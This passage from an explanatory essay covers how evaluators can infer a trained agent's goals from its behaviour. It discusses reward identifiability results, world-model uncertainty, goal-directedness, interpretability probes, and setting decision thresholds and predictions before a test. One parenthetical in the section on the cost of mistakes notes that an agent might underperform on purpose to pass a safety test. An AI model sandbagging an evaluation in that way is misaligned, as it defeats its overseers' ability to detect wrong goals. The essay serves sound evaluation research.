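Simplicity favours the wrong answer only if the true planner and reward are more complex than these alternatives, and they may not be, even though the alternatives are close to the minimum complexity. Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that the true pair is more complex, but their arguments are qualitative and concern people. A sensible account of a person would have to specify, for example, how much irrelevant numbers affect what they will pay for chocolate or wine, and people disagree about which choices are irrational.

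If a small grid agent takes a nearly optimal route in every level, the shortest program for its policy may well be "maximise the discounted reward for reaching the station". The habit explanation would need that program plus an instruction to ignore the reward, so it would be slightly longer.

The perverse explanation would also be slightly longer, but how much this matters depends on the programming language used to write the explanations. Under a standard simplicity prior, each extra bit halves an explanation's plausibility, so ten extra bits make it about 1,000 times less plausible. A language designed for minimising costs could make the perverse explanation the shorter one.

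When an agent takes a detour, the more plausible explanations are that it is a limited planner whose goal is the station or a capable planner whose goal is the tile. Either explanation could have the shorter description, so favouring simplicity may rule out the strangest explanations without settling which of these two is correct.

### Assuming that the agent is optimal

Amin and Singh (2016) reach a much more optimistic conclusion in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. They assume that the agent always acts optimally and that the observer can choose the agent's environments.

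One of their examples closely resembles the blue tile. An agent always takes the shortest path to a square x, and some of its paths cross a square y. It may value only x, or it may also value y a little. When the observer adds walls so that x is at least 11 steps away and y at most 4, the agent goes to y, which shows that it values y. With a discount factor of 0.8, choosing y at 4 steps over x at 11 would mean the agent values y at least $0.8^7$, or about 21%, as much as x.

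An observer with complete control over the environment can measure the reward of every square. Suppose there are 100 squares. The observer first has the agent choose between staying on a square and moving to another. Each experiment compares up to 50 pairs, so 7 experiments find the best square and 7 more find the worst. On every other square, the agent then chooses between staying and a gamble that leads to the worst square with probability $\alpha$ and to the best one otherwise. If it stays, the square is worth at least as much as the gamble. By adjusting $\alpha$ over 7 more experiments, the observer can measure each reward to within 1% of the range from worst to best. The total is 21 experiments, and it grows only logarithmically with the number of squares and the accuracy required.

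Some ambiguity remains because multiplying all rewards by a positive number, or adding the same amount to every square, never changes which behaviour is optimal. No experiment can rule out the possibility that an agent values every square equally, since any behaviour is consistent with that.

Real observers have less control than the theory assumes. In one test, Amin and Singh could only build walls in a 10-by-10 grid where the best square was worth 10. Their best estimates of the squares' values from a single maze were still wrong by more than 5 on some square, but choosing a series of informative mazes worked better. Arghal and colleagues point out that the theory also requires the agent to see everything and generalise perfectly to new environments, and they doubt that language-model agents meet these conditions.

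The two results are compatible because Amin and Singh allow only one planner, a perfect one, while Armstrong and Mindermann allow every planner. An evaluator has to choose a range of planners between these extremes, and a wrong choice can lead them to infer the wrong reward. In *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2024) work out how ambiguous the reward remains under each of the standard models of behaviour, and how far an agent can depart from a model before the inference fails.

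A common model assumes that the agent takes better actions more often. Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues (2025), in *Supervised Reward Inference*, summarise an earlier result about it: the inferred reward reliably leads to the right behaviour only if the agent takes the best action most often. Occasional random steps therefore do little harm. But if an agent makes the same mistake every time it reaches a certain square, the method will treat the mistake as something it wants. (Risk aversion allows a similar exchange, since a cautious planner can pass for a risk-neutral one with a different utility function.)

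### A known goal and unknown beliefs

Even a competent agent with a known goal can be hard to predict in a new setting. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) assumes that an agent maximises a reward the observer can see, and that it correctly predicts the effects of its decisions in its training environment. The observer doesn't know the agent's world model, its internal account of what causes what.

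In the main example, a medical AI chooses between treatments A and B. Patients have one of two blood-pressure levels, and 40% of the patients it sees in training have level 1. At that level, B always succeeds and A succeeds half the time. The AI then moves to a group of patients who have taken a second drug that fixes their blood pressure at level 1.

For the 40% of patients who would have had level 1 without the drug, the training data show how well each treatment works, and this group adds 0.2 to B's advantage in the overall success rate. For the other 60%, the data show only how the treatments work at their natural blood pressure. The AI could believe that once these patients take the drug, B always fails and A always works, or the reverse. Its estimate of B's overall advantage can therefore be anything from $0.2 - 0.6 = -0.4$ to $0.2 + 0.6 = 0.8$. Because this range includes zero, the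 AI's past behaviour can't rule out either treatment.

The range is narrower when the new condition was common in training. If 90% of patients had been at level 1, with the same success rates, B's advantage would lie between 0.35 and 0.55, and the observer could predict that the AI would choose B.

The range widens if the AI pursues a proxy for the recorded outcome. If at least 90% of the cases recorded as successes at level 1 also count as successes under the proxy, the range is −0.64 to 0.82. If the observer knows nothing about how the proxy relates to the recorded outcome, the range is −1 to 1, so the past behaviour does not narrow it at all.

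Bellot and colleagues also prove that observing an agent in several environments it understands can tighten the bounds. The extra environments help because the agent is assumed to be competent in all of them. But an agent that has only seen blue tiles on open floor could believe almost anything about a blue tile in a doorway, so its first route through such a doorway is weak evidence of its goal.

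### Is there anything objective to measure?

*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (Rajcic and Søgaard, 2025) argues that nobody can objectively measure how goal-directed an agent is. One difficulty is deciding how precisely to describe the goal. A mouse that runs to a piece of cheese may want that piece, any cheese or any food, and it may want it now or later. An observer can always add another condition, however many they have already tested. An agent that visits blue tiles may similarly be pursuing any tiles, anything blue, or only blue tiles close to its route.

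It is also hard to separate an agent's goal from its ability to achieve it. In a maze without cheese, every policy gets the same amount of cheese, so a mouse that wants only cheese does no better than one that wanders at random. Rajcic and Søgaard accept that scoring an agent against its own abilities may reduce this problem, but they see a harder one when agents interact. If two mice compete for cheese and one turns away from it, that mouse may be bluffing or have a poor sense of smell. Working out which requires modelling what each mouse thinks the other will do, and the calculation soon becomes unmanageable.

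They conclude that a measure of goal-directedness describes how well an agent fits the observer's model, not a property of the agent itself.

Instrumentalists can accept much of this. They hold, in a view associated with the philosopher Daniel Dennett, that we can legitimately attribute a goal to something if doing so predicts its behaviour well. Bellot and colleagues give the example of a bear that hibernates as if it believed that cold makes food scarce. Whatever goes on in the bear's head, the description is useful because it helps predict what bears will do as the climate changes.

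*Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) adds that several similar attributions may make the same predictions, and there may be no fact about which is correct. This limits how specific an attribution can be but doesn't make it meaningless. The paper also explains that an observer can usually take an animal's basic drives for granted and infer its beliefs from its behaviour, but a language model is harder to interpret because both its goals and its beliefs are uncertain.

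The instrumentalist reply seems right for an evaluator's purposes. An evaluator can test "wants blue tiles" against "wants blue things" because they predict different behaviour on a level with a blue door. If the agent will never meet a blue object other than the tiles, the difference doesn't matter. Rajcic and Søgaard grant that measures of goal-directedness can be useful in suitable settings if researchers state their assumptions. But a goal attribution is only as reliable as the range of situations in which it has been tested. "Wants the coin" predicted the CoinRun agent's behaviour well on every training level, but not on test levels where the coin had been moved.

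### What developers can add

Armstrong (2020) writes in *Learning human preferences* that, under his earlier result, observers can still learn about an agent's preferences, but they need some assumptions that don't come from behaviour, such as which actions count as mistakes. A few labelled examples would be enough in the optimistic case, but in the pessimistic case preferences and biases are too entangled for examples to separate them.

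The developers of an artificial agent have more to go on. They chose the learning algorithm, the amount of random exploration, the discount factor and the training reward. The probability of a policy under a given reward is

$$P(\pi \mid R) = \sum_p P(\pi \mid R, p)\,P(p)$$

and an outside observer has little basis for assigning $P(p)$, the probability of each planner. A developer can often exclude most of them. For a Q-learning agent with $\varepsilon = 0.1$, for example, the code excludes a planner that selects the action with the lowest estimated value, and one that ignores its estimates half the time.

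Developers can also test an explanation by changing the planner, for example by marking the shortest route for it. Before the change, an agent with a limited planner that is pursuing the station may take the same detour as an agent with a capable planner that is pursuing the tile. Once the route is marked, the first agent should follow it, while the second should still go to the tile. An explanation then has to fit the agent's behaviour both before and after the change. A sceptic can always invent a planner that fits both, but it may contradict what the developers know about the code.

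Even this does not rule out the perverse planner with the opposite reward, because the sceptic can reverse the modified planner too. This is harmless for a developer, since both explanations predict the same behaviour before and after any change. The difference matters to someone who wants to give an agent what it wants, which is the problem Armstrong and Mindermann had in mind, with people as the agents.

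These advantages are limited because an agent may have learned to pursue something other than its known training reward. And when a neural network chooses actions directly, as in PPO, researchers can't find out what it is planning for by reading the code.

In another approach, Schwarzer and colleagues trained a network to infer rewards from behaviour, using many examples where the reward was known and without modelling the planner. Their method came close to the best possible score on an existing benchmark of flawed behaviour. They prove that, with enough data, it makes the best possible inference as long as the new behaviour comes from the same kind of agent. To apply the method to trained agents, a developer would need to know what the example agents were really pursuing. Labelling them by their training reward could repeat the original mistake, because the CoinRun agents would be labelled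 as coin-seekers.

Starace and Soule (2025), in *Behavioral Inference at Scale*, tested how well classifiers could infer an agent's motivation and moral outlook from its behaviour. They had a language model, Llama 3.1-8B, play characters in grid worlds. They assigned each character one of four motivations (wealth, safety, exploration or speed) and one of nine moral outlooks, such as "lawful good", so the correct labels were known. The trained classifiers identified the motivation in 98% to 100% of cases, but the best identified the outlook in only 34%, compared with 11% for guessing.

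A desire for wealth or speed affects many of a character's moves, whereas a character may help a stranger out of either kindness or calculation. The classifiers also did worse on characters played by other models. Their high scores for motivation therefore depended on having a short list of candidate motivations and labelled examples from the same model.

### Looking inside the agent

Evidence about an agent's internal workings can distinguish between explanations that fit the same behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann give the example of Alice, who calls Bob's bet in a poker game. She may want to win his money and think she has the better hand, or she may want to flatter him by losing and think he has the better hand. The two rewards are exact opposites in this situation, but both lead her to call.

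Her algorithm could show whether she wants to win or lose. If it estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls when the chance is above 50%, she wants the money. If it estimates the chance from Bob's confident manner and calls when it is below 50%, she wants to lose. But this works only if the variable called "chance of winning" represents that chance. A neural network has no such labels, so researchers have to work out what its internal signals mean. The maps that Arghal and colleagues decoded show how uncertain that can be.

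Rajcic and Søgaard raise two further problems. Different networks can implement the same goal in different ways, so a probe that works on one may fail on another. A mouse could also seek cheese while representing only "something yellow", so its goal depends partly on what is yellow in its surroundings.

They also trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two tasks, and then trained classifiers to tell from a network's weights which task it had learned. The classifiers did no better than chance. This is only weak evidence against probing in general, because probes usually read a network's activity as it processes an input, and that activity can carry information that is hard to extract from raw weights.

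Internal evidence is most useful when it predicts the effect of changing a signal inside the agent. If a signal seems to represent the value of the blue tile, suppressing it should remove the detour and leave the agent's other navigation intact. Even if that happens, the signal might do something else in levels that weren't tested.

### The cost of each mistake

An evaluator doesn't have to be certain before acting. Let $q$ be the probability that the agent has a wrong goal, $C_{\text{miss}}$ the cost of overlooking one, and $C_{\text{false}}$ the cost of treating a harmless agent as misaligned. It is worth treating the agent as misaligned if

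$$q > \frac{C_{\text{false}}}{C_{\text{false}} + C_{\text{miss}}}$$

If overlooking a wrong goal is 50 times as harmful as a false alarm, acting is justified once the probability of a wrong goal exceeds about 2%, compared with 50% if the two errors are equally harmful. The same evidence can therefore justify holding back an agent that will control machinery and ignoring the detour in a classroom demonstration. False alarms also do lasting harm, since a team that keeps redesigning sound rewards may stop taking warnings seriously.

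With a low threshold, the main danger is an explanation by incompetence that can absorb any result. Suppose the agent follows the tile to a new position, and someone suggests that it has misread the new layout as well. When it ignores a marked route, the reply is that it can't read the marking. Each suggestion may be reasonable, but together they predict nothing. (An agent could also underperform on purpose, as Arghal and colleagues note, if failing a safety test served its goal.)

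An explanation flexible enough to fit any result gains less support from the result that occurs than one that predicted it. Suppose a test has four possible results and "some kind of incompetence" gives each a probability of 0.25. If the tile explanation gives one result a probability of 0.9 and that result occurs, the odds shift in favour of the tile explanation by a factor of 3.6. Three such results in independent tests shift them by a factor of about 47. A specific form of incompetence could do much better, but only if its supporters say in advance what it predicts.

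Goal explanations can be just as flexible. If the agent skips the tile in some levels, someone can propose that it wants tiles only when they are near a wall, or only before its tenth step. Armstrong and Mindermann make the related point that an agent's failure to achieve something achievable doesn't show that it wanted to fail.

### Stating predictions before the test

Before running the test, the evaluator can guard against both kinds of flexibility by writing down what each explanation predicts. The evaluator should specify a particular limitation, such as planning only three moves ahead, and a particular goal. The predictions should include the expected rate of detours under each explanation and what the change to the environment should not affect, such as the agent's success on levels without tiles.

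Suppose the evaluator plans to move the tile to the other side of the route in 100 new layouts. Those who think the agent has a false map predict about 10 visits to the tile, and those who think the tile is its goal predict about 80. If the agent visits it 60 times, both predictions are wrong. Chance would typically move the count by about 3 visits under the first prediction and 4 under the second, so 60 is much too far from either to be put down to chance. If the two sides hadn't written down their predictions, each could easily have counted the result in its favour.

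The evaluator can then propose a new explanation, perhaps that the agent wants the tile but sometimes fails to find it. This explanation needs its own prediction and new layouts, because the evaluator based it on the first 100 and can't use those to test it too.
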